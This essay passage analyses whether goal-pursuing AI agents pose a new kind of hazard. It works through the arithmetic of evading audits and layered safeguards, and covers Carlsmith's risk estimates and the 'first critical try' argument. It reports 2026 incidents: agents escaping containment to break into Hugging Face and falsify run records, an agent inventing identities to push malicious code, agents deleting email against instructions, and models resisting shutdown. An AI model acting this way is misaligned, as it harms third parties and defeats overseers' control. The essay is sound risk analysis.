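The premise about resources and interruption is more abstract, but arithmetic can illustrate it. Suppose the invoice agent earns one point for each of 1,000 invoices paid by Friday, and there is a 10% chance that an auditor will stop the work before it earns anything. The risk of an audit lowers its expected score by 100 points. If the agent can avoid the audit by spending the time it takes to pay five invoices, doing so raises its expected score by 95 points, even though nobody gave it the goal of avoiding auditors. More money or computers could raise its score in the same way.

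If the company deducts 1,000 points whenever it catches the agent avoiding an audit, avoidance raises the agent's expected score only when the chance of being caught is below 9.5%. The agent's choice therefore depends heavily on what it knows about its overseers. A chess program models its opponent's possible moves but not the person who might unplug it. An agent that reads the company's mailbox could learn that the accountant samples payments on Fridays. Wiener made a similar point about ancient slaveholders, who wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

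Krakovna goes further and claims that sufficiently advanced systems would by default develop drives to preserve themselves and gain resources, whatever their objective. This is probably too strong. An agent whose only task is to fill in one form gains almost nothing from extra computing power. If an agent's score depends partly on being audited honestly, dodging the audit lowers its score. The claim is most plausible for open-ended goals, such as increasing profits, where more resources nearly always help.

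The argument also assumes that the system's goals differ from its overseers', since a system that shared their goals would have little reason to get past their safeguards. Krakovna gives two reasons to expect such a difference. First, developers may leave something important out of the objective, and a system that optimises the rest will often push the missing variable to an extreme. Second, understanding human values is different from adopting them. People understand that evolution favoured whatever led to more descendants, but they don't adopt that as their own aim, and they eat sugar because they like it. So a system's good comprehension makes the airport example look dated, but doesn't ensure that the system shares its overseers' goals.

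The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes this condition an explicit part of his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He then estimates the chance of each of six steps, from people being able to build such systems, through a lasting difficulty in making them safe, to a permanent loss of human control that amounts to a catastrophe. In 2021 he multiplied these estimates and got about a 5% chance that all six would happen by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

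Setting out the steps lets a critic say exactly which one is wrong. But the final probability is very sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% give under 5%, and few people could justify choosing one figure over the other on questions like these. Carlsmith's number is best read as a statement of his own uncertainty.

### Random faults and searching systems

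Engineers often put several safeguards in a row because independent failures rarely coincide. Suppose the company protects its bank account with a payment limit, a check on the supplier's details and an automatic fraud filter, and each fails once in 100 random challenges. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. A company that faces 1,000 challenges a year would on average wait 1,000 years for a forged invoice to get through.

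Now suppose a system makes a million independent attempts. The chance that at least one passes all three safeguards is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This result alone does not distinguish a search from bad luck, because a million random challenges would also have a 63% chance of producing a failure. The system only reaches a million challenges sooner, because it can generate its own instead of waiting for them to arrive.

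The difference is much larger if the system keeps each partial success. It works on the payment limit until that fails, which takes 100 attempts on average, then does the same with the supplier check and the filter. The average total is 300 attempts instead of a million. Similarly, a burglar opening a three-digit combination lock needs at most 30 tries instead of 1,000 if each wheel clicks at the right number. Random faults can also persist, as when a broken alarm stays broken until someone tests it, but nothing directs the next fault at the next safeguard.

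These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts. Suppose instead that staff notice each one with a fixed probability and shut the system down when they do. If each attempt still has a 1% chance of success and the system keeps its progress, its chance of passing all three safeguards is

(0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × d))³

where d is the chance that staff notice a failed attempt.

| Chance that staff notice a failed attempt | Chance that the system passes all three safeguards |
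|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.08% |

Even modest monitoring helps a great deal, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in auditing. But the table's figures depend on the system being unable to predict which attempts staff will notice. If it can, it can avoid those attempts, and d falls. The figures also depend on staff stopping the system once they notice an attempt, and Knight Capital's staff did not act on the warnings they had. An off switch is of little use if staff don't know when to press it. Wiener compared people who lack timely information about a machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but fall because they cannot feel what position they are in.

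The other assumptions are also rough. Attempts are rarely independent, because a safeguard that blocks one forged invoice will probably block a near copy. The system also has to recognize when it has passed the first safeguard, and any gap it opens has to stay open. A bank that resets everything after each failed login removes the advantage of partial success.

The figure of one failure in 100 is harder to apply to a system that searches for gaps, because engineers estimate such rates from the mix of cases they expect. Suppose a bug makes the payment limit ignore invoices in Icelandic krónur, which make up one invoice in 100,000. In ordinary use, the limit works 99.999% of the time. A system that discovers the bug can enter every payment in krónur, and the limit then never works. When a capable system is searching for gaps, whether one exists matters more than how often it would come up by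 chance.

### The objection from computer security

Human attackers already search for gaps, and security engineers work to stop them. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed out that criminals constantly attack computers with viruses and other malware. Security engineers assume that someone will try millions of passwords, not just that a customer might guess one by chance, so they limit the number of tries, keep logs and pay testers to break in. They also deal with dishonest employees, who know the company's routines and have legitimate passwords. They would recognize the calculation about three safeguards as a familiar argument for locking an account after a few wrong passwords.

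Proponents of this view reply that with these systems, the product itself searches for weaknesses. A homeowner can buy a better alarm without making burglars more skilled, but when a company buys a more capable agent to handle disputed invoices, the agent is also better at finding weaknesses. The company gives it passwords and access to the mailbox because it needs them for its work. Since the same agent is both the attacker and the service, the company can't remove one without giving up the other.

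Whether this is a difference in kind depends on which older practice one compares it with. The nearest computing precedent for a program that gets past its owner's controls is a virus or worm, but the worms of the 1980s used methods of attack that their writers had chosen, as Morris's did. A goal-pursuing agent could devise a method that nobody gave it and use it against a company that installed it on purpose, which no payroll or banking program did. So the risk has no precedent if only earlier computers count.

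The hazard has precedents if human organisations count. An embezzling bookkeeper uses the access that the job requires and knows when the auditors come. Whole industries can also evade the governments that regulate them. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, compares a future AI industry to oil and tobacco companies, which people built and then found hard to regulate because the companies interfered with the regulators. It also describes a way to lose control in which no single system deceives anyone. Automated companies trade mostly with one another, each pursuing something like profit and market share, and people come to depend on them so heavily that shutting them down would cause famine. This scenario depends on competition among firms rather than on systems that model their overseers.

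The method test gives different results for two branches of engineering. An engineer who estimates a valve's failure rate from past performance assumes that the future will resemble the past. An intelligent search breaks that assumption, so for this engineer the difference is one of kind. Security engineers never relied on the assumption, and many of their usual measures, including least privilege, still apply to an agent. The company can also send the logs to a machine the agent can't reach, and divide duties to hinder the agent as it would to hinder a dishonest bookkeeper.

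But security is rarely perfect, and it works partly because human attackers get tired, run out of money or fear prison. An agent has few of these limits and is easy to copy. Within security, this is the strongest reason to think that goal-pursuing systems are a different kind of hazard. It depends on the agent finding gaps faster than defenders close them, and defenders can use AI too. At present levels of ability, the product's search looks like a severe form of the insider problem. But if a system understood the company's defences far better than the people who built them, the company might have no existing safeguard that it could adapt.

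### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, deny that people can count on learning from early failures with AI as they did with boilers and aeroplanes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare building a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, with three hard kinds of engineering.

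Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would combine the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they cannot repair it after launch, and conditions in space are never quite those of the test chamber. A reactor is controllable because a small share of its neutrons, less than 1%, appear with a delay, which slows the chain reaction enough for control rods to work. If the reaction can sustain itself without those late neutrons, power can rise faster than operators can respond. In computer security, an opponent looks for the unusual case that no honest user would have tried. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the makers of a superintelligence would understand it much less well than physicists understand a reactor.

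The comparisons explain why a single attempt may be hard to rescue, but they don't show that nobody could learn from it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another team's software was written for metric ones. The agency investigated, and later probes reached Mars. Chernobyl was a far larger disaster, and engineers still modified other reactors of the same design afterwards.

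The "first critical try" argument concerns a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last. When a weak system tries to escape control, people stop it and study what went wrong. Above some level of ability, an attempt succeeds and people cannot undo the result. The first system above that level is the first critical try, and its safeguards have to work even though engineers have tested them only on weaker systems. If a system can model its overseers, it may behave well during tests only because it would gain nothing by misbehaving yet.

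Wiener had already described a version of this in his example of a war machine. He wrote that nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to provide the experience would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to rely on games, so its first real test would be an actual war.

For the argument to work, no weaker failure may teach the lesson first. Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis denies exactly this, since they expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while it is still fairly harmless. Suppose that each of ten successive systems has a 20% chance of exposing a certain fault in time for engineers to fix it. If those chances are independent, the fault survives all ten with probability

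0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

With 30 systems the figure is about 0.1%, so a long, gradual series would make a surprise unlikely. But if the fault stays hidden in all the systems for the same reason, such as an ability to recognise a test, the chances are not independent and more systems add little reassurance. What engineers learn from earlier systems also has to apply to later ones. By building a monitor that catches a clumsy agent, they may learn nothing about catching one that knows how the monitor works.

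So even if the first system to cross the threshold is extremely dangerous, the premise can still be wrong, which would be reassuring, if weaker systems make the same mistakes where people can see them and the fixes still work on their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares have a harder case to make here than with the space probe. It is not enough to say that the final failure would be permanent, because they also need to explain why many years of partial failures would leave people unprepared.

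Krakovna offers a partial explanation that doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. Governments and universities respond slowly, so even a rise to superhuman ability over months or years might be too fast for them. Meanwhile, companies have strong incentives to keep improving their systems. She also predicted that researchers would be tempted to skip inconvenient containment measures. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had put too much trust in companies to take basic precautions, which makes her prediction look sensible. But the claim that warnings will come and people may not act on them quickly enough is weaker than the original one.

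A single threshold is also too simple a picture, because AI abilities improve unevenly. A system might be better than any human at breaking into computers but very bad at keeping a power station running. An early attempt to escape control could then be alarming but incomplete, which would warn people. A system could also do permanent damage well before it was superintelligent. Dietterich and Horvitz worried about autonomous systems with access to large weapons or to machines that make biologically active molecules, and noted that such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

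Ordinary engineering also has critical tries, where a failure leaves no chance to do better next time. The officers who checked the satellites at NORAD in 1979 would have had no second chance after a mistaken nuclear launch. But everyone there knew which decision was irreversible, so the military could require human review and extra checks before it could be made. With a goal-pursuing system that finds its own means, nobody may know beforehand which task or new model will be the one where the safeguards have to work.

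## Do general systems act against instructions when nobody attacks them?

An agent could do harm even when nobody misleads it, and the three views lead to different predictions about when it would. On the continuity view, agents overstep mostly where people have skipped basic precautions or described the task badly, and they do it clumsily. Researchers who doubt that the old methods work on trained models expect training to reward habits that nobody specified, and those habits to show up in other tasks. If goal-pursuing systems are a new kind of hazard, we would expect agents to choose harmful means when those serve the goal, and to collect passwords and access along the way. We would expect this more often as tasks get harder and agents become more capable.

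These predictions overlap, so a single incident seldom shows which is right. It also matters whether anybody had forbidden what the agent did. If a manager tells an invoice agent not to change a supplier's bank details and it changes them anyway, it has disobeyed. If its only instruction was to pay suppliers on time, and it reads the finance director's private email to find a missing order number, it has gone beyond its instructions without breaking any. The incidents of 2026 include both kinds, and some are hard to classify.

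### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof that it got in. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. The agents escaped containment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

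Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them used a message board that other agents had improvised. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

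Most of the agents that OpenAI launched therefore had no part in the attack. But few of those that could have joined stayed out. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without its usual filters.

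Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not steal the answers to their test as early accounts had said. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Most of what they did afterwards was an attempt to get past this check, and they hoped that private files at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

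Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
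| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the break-in was an intended part of its work, and many wrote that it was not. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records do not support the suggestion Fortune (2026) made in July that the models may not have seen any of this as cheating and were just completing a task.

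Such scruples occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent decided that another's activity was malicious and did not take part. A second asked the board for permission to email a researcher who owned a private dataset, and a third vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. The agent that had asked obeyed the veto, though both were probably involved in breaking into a company at the time. None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

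The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs. About 7% of the records contain altered entries, and all the alterations were small, obvious tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. But they did mislead people outside OpenAI, for example by giving harmful files at Hugging Face innocuous descriptions.

Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. This fits poorly with the theory that goal-pursuing systems will try to preserve themselves. Some volunteers were reluctant, and one tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. The agents' interest in passwords and shared infrastructure fits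 the theory better, since more access would have helped with almost any task on the board.

These findings have major limitations. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues disclose the main redactions and say they stand by their conclusions. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the counts of motives are less so because nobody had time to check them closely.

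### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI's own explanation starts with the tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and some probably cannot be solved in the intended way, because the weakness in question doesn't let anyone reach the flag. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Compared task by task,

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

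so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI gave them more room to reason, which for some was far more than any customer gets.

Training had prepared the models for this. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that models had earned rewards for similar shortcuts. One agent had to rebuild a software library by feeding inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It found a way to read the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and received the reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, on a site with no way to set it. It gave itself administrator powers and changed the time. This kind of probing became more common during part of the training of the model that later led the attack.

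The message board has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes some of them generalised this to leaving notes for one another wherever they could. In May, two months before the break-in, an agent that could not get a protein database during a training run left a note asking any other agent to upload it.

This history probably supports the view about trained systems more than the other two. Nobody wrote a rule telling agents to search for a way round an obstacle, and nobody could have found such a rule by reading the model's weights. Agents learned the habit from scores that rewarded the result regardless of the method. An engineer can say roughly where the habit came from, but can't delete it the way one could delete the old function on Knight Capital's eighth server.

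### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month, while testing seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking practice. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so in this case the agents did not have to escape the test environment to reach real targets.

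In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm.

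| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start something like this unprompted. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and it left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so the nine runs with bad behaviour were not independent.

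A gap between two models can also reflect a difference in skill rather than willingness. If a newer model completed an attack in 30% of runs in some future test and an older one in 6%, the newer model might just be better at carrying out the attack.

It would be tempting to conclude that the newer model was five times as willing to attack. But when a test counts completed attacks,

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

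If both models attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but the newer one succeeds in 75% of its attempts and the older one in 15%, the newer model succeeds in 30% of all runs and the older in 6%, purely because of a difference in ability. The gap could equally come entirely from how often each model attempts an attack. The distinction matters little to the victim, but it matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to change how the model behaves or how closely to confine it.

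### Faulty set-ups or chosen means

The people who investigated these cases describe them in two quite different ways, one of which focuses on oversight. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Jungco takes a similar view of the AISI case in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. She writes that it does not show agents to be inherently malicious, and that trouble comes when people give an agent a goal, tools and permissions without matching continuous oversight.

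A good deal of evidence supports this reading. Every one of these tests asked models to hack, with the filters against hacking turned off. OpenAI set tasks that may have had no solution, and its training had rewarded workarounds. AISI's prompt was faulty in some runs. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope, and that an error put the intended entry point on the forbidden list. This left no permitted route to a solution for an agent that believed the prompt. The prompt also set no rules for the public internet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI's technical report lists this among five factors that may have contributed.

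The best evidence on this side comes from experiments OpenAI ran after the break-in. It measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround the company's models in ordinary products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and has an interest in the result, but a model with a fixed goal of breaking in would be unlikely to respond so strongly to a change of set-up.

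A hundredfold drop may still leave a problem. If the agents had acted independently, it would have cut 700 attackers to about seven, but these agents recruited one another. With a hundredth as many willing to start, the attack might never have begun, or seven agents might have persuaded hundreds to join. Testing agents one at a time can't show which would have happened.

On the other reading, the systems chose harmful means that nobody had requested, and the set-up only gave them the chance. OpenAI wrote that the actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents' written reasoning is the strongest support for this reading, since a misunderstanding cannot explain why an agent writes that something is out of scope and then does it. AISI's faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour either, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had all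 the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

The two readings explain different parts of what happened, so they conflict less than they appear to. Faulty set-ups explain why the agents had the opportunity and a reason to look for another way, but not why that way was an attack on a third party. Suppose a company gives its fixed payment program an invoice that matches no order, and mistakenly leaves the program connected to the whole internet. The program puts the invoice in the queue for a clerk. The open connection is a real fault, but it would cause harm only if somebody else exploited it.

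A company also can't avoid this difficulty by setting only tasks that have a solution. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it is hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Ordinary work is harder to control, because invoices arrive for goods that nobody ordered and suppliers don't answer. An agent that handles exceptions will face tasks every day that it can't properly finish, and the right response is usually to stop and report that it can't.

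### Overstepping outside hacking tests

If agents disobeyed only because of unusual test conditions, they should follow instructions in ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but Milli Chronicle (2026) reported in March that researchers had collected milder incidents from everyday use of systems made by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and X. One system deleted and archived large numbers of emails without the user's consent, and wrote that this broke its explicit instructions. Another was told not to alter some computer code, but created a second process to make the change.

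These cases are less dramatic than a break-in, but they are more direct evidence on this question because a user had forbidden the act. The collection leaves out the far larger number of tasks that went normally, so it can't show whether the behaviour is common or extremely rare. A language model's admission is also weak evidence of why it did something, since it may just be agreeing with an annoyed user.

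Irregular, a security company, ran experiments that were closer to everyday use than the hacking tests, though still not everyday use. Its agents ran on publicly available models and still took offensive actions against the organisation they were supposed to be working for, including disabling its defences. Irregular says the likely causes include obstacles in the agents' environment and feedback between agents, which matches what happened at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A fault in one company's configuration is therefore unlikely to explain all these incidents, though the companies all train their models in broadly similar ways.

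### The criticism of laboratory studies

Before 2026, most evidence that AI systems act against their users' wishes came from experiments designed to elicit such behaviour, and those experiments had serious critics. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compared research on scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky raised with sign language, and at first Nim seemed to combine signs into sentences. Terrace later studied the video recordings and found that Nim was mostly imitating signs his teachers had just made.

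Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in the work on AI. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, described models in terms suited to human minds, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. Many studies also had no proper control condition, so readers couldn't tell whether a model had misbehaved from its own inclination or because the scenario nearly amounted to an instruction to do so. Several of these critics worked at AISI, which reported an incident of its own a year later.

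Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda pointed out that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade replied with further experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), where several models sometimes interfered even after being explicitly told not to.

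Some of this criticism does not apply to the 2026 incidents. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI had written a scenario to tempt an agent into attacking an outside company or deceiving a stranger. The investigators could also count runs, so their evidence was more than anecdotal. Hugging Face lost private data and a volunteer programmer had to fend off invented people, whether or not the agents schemed in any deep sense.

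These findings still need proper controls. AISI's runs with and without the faulty prompt allow a rough comparison, but the prompts differed by accident, and later agents inherited material from earlier ones. OpenAI's test with its product set-up is closer to a proper control, but it changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them made the difference. A good experiment would give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks, with and without an explicit ban on touching outside systems, and keep the agents separate from one another.

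Ambiguous instructions may explain part of the Hugging Face case too. OpenAI told agents in the prompt to use only the intended weakness, and that they would fail otherwise. A person would take that as a prohibition, but it can also be read as describing how the work is marked, and many agents treated it that way. They then received requests and assignments from other agents on the board, which they may have taken for legitimate orders. This would explain much of the cheating, but it explains the break-in less well, because the agents wrote in their own notes that nobody had authorised it.

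The agents wrote of "altruism" and "sacrifice", and such human language can also mislead readers into imagining loyal comrades. Models learn to write from human text, so an agent that writes about sacrifice may be continuing a familiar kind of story. The notes are better evidence when they match what an agent did next, as when one agent asked for permission to send an email, was refused, and did not send it.

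It is also unclear what the agents believed was real. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Bad behaviour in a test is harder to interpret for the same reason, and AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it believed to be real. That would be little comfort to a company that lets an agent use the internet, because the agent would be treating real people as part of a test.

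### The Morris worm and the agents of 2026

Hackers broke into companies long before 2026, and the Morris worm did more than its maker intended on other people's machines. OpenAI largely accepts the comparison with older attacks. It writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and it still recommends least privilege, separation and strong authentication.

Morris chose the worm's methods in advance, so administrators who had studied it knew everything it could do, and a patch would have stopped it for good. The agents at OpenAI had no preset list of methods. When OpenAI closed one way out in early July, new agents found another within days.

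The worm also multiplied by copying itself, whereas OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, and the agents shared what they learned. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, which tested it, improved it and divided up the remaining work. Human hackers have always worked this way, so an experienced security engineer would find little on the message board that was new in principle. But before AI agents, a program released by accident could not collaborate in this way.

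Morris's mistake was to make the worm reinstall itself one time in seven. A much lower rate would have done far less harm. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in can identify impossible tasks, missing filters and badly chosen rewards, and OpenAI can correct each of them. But these corrections don't specify what an agent should do when it next meets an obstacle that nobody foresaw, whereas Morris wrote his worm's responses himself.

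## Does putting many abilities in one system add risk?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could read a research paper, attack a server and persuade one another to help, and they used all of these abilities in the break-in. A fair test of whether breadth itself adds risk compares a general system with a set of narrow systems that can together do the same things, rather than with a single narrow system. Instead of its invoice agent, for example, the company could buy one program to read invoices, one to check for fraud, one to write to suppliers and one to make payments.

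Putting many abilities in one system could add risk in three ways. A single fault could disrupt many jobs at once, the system could combine harmless steps into a harmful result, and it could give users abilities they did not have before. The evidence for these three risks varies a good deal.

### One fault in many places

A common-mode failure is one fault that makes many supposedly separate systems fail together. Suppose that each of the company's four programs breaks down on one day in 100, independently of the others. The share of days on which at least one is down is

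1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

but all four are down together only once in 100 million days. A general agent that breaks down on one day in 100 stops all four jobs each time. The company loses the same amount of work on average either way, but with separate programs the fraud check is usually still running when the invoice reader fails.

Security researchers have long made this argument about ordinary software. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's near-monopoly had created a "monoculture", like a region where every farmer plants the same crop. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but that only a mixture of systems protects against an attack on a weakness they all share. The trade association that published their report had already campaigned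 against Microsoft, but later events supported their general point.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting computers, and Windows machines running it crashed. Microsoft counted 8.5 million of them, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Microsoft said the disruption was wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*).

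A common-mode failure only requires many important organisations to depend on the same component. The component doesn't need to be general or have a near-monopoly. Falcon is a narrow system, and Windows machines without it kept working. More organisations can depend on a general model than on a narrow one. A fault in Epic's sepsis model could only affect hospitals, whereas a fault in a popular language model could affect hospitals, banks and law firms in the same week, as could a fault in an operating system.

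Narrow products may also be less separate than they look. A company that buys an invoice reader from one vendor and a fraud checker from another may be buying the same language model twice, with different instructions.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying two different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

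| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

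Random choice is a weak standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracted a particular wrong answer, and then calculated

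κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means two models share no more errors than expected, and a κ of 1 means they share all of them. Tieman and Markou also measured how alike the models' writing was by checking how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together. The average κ was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help identify pairs with fewer shared errors. The models still share more errors than expected, but the excess is smaller than the leaderboard figures suggest, and choosing models carefully might halve it.

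Different people make the same mistakes too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote their own program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. The researchers traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or particularly hard.

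Using several programs was still a useful safeguard, though shared mistakes weakened it. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures.

### Why a second model may be a weak check

Suppose the invoice agent misreads 2% of invoices, and the company has a second model read them too. If the two disagree, a clerk looks at the invoice, so a mistake gets through only when both models make the same one. If the second model repeats 2% of the first model's mistakes, one invoice in 2,500 gets through with an error. If it repeats half of them, one in 100 does. The second model could be right about 98% of all invoices in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the first model's mistakes it will catch.

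Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to mark other models. The marker overrated weaker models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them, and it often overrated models from its own company even more. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A company that uses an expensive model to supervise a cheap one will therefore tend to overrate the cheap one.

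Using models from different vendors is a partial remedy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. It also points out that even a large group of models judges work against a specification that none of them wrote. If the company's written procedure contains an outdated approval limit, three models may all approve an invoice that exceeds the current one. Calling the procurement department is a better check because it draws on different information.

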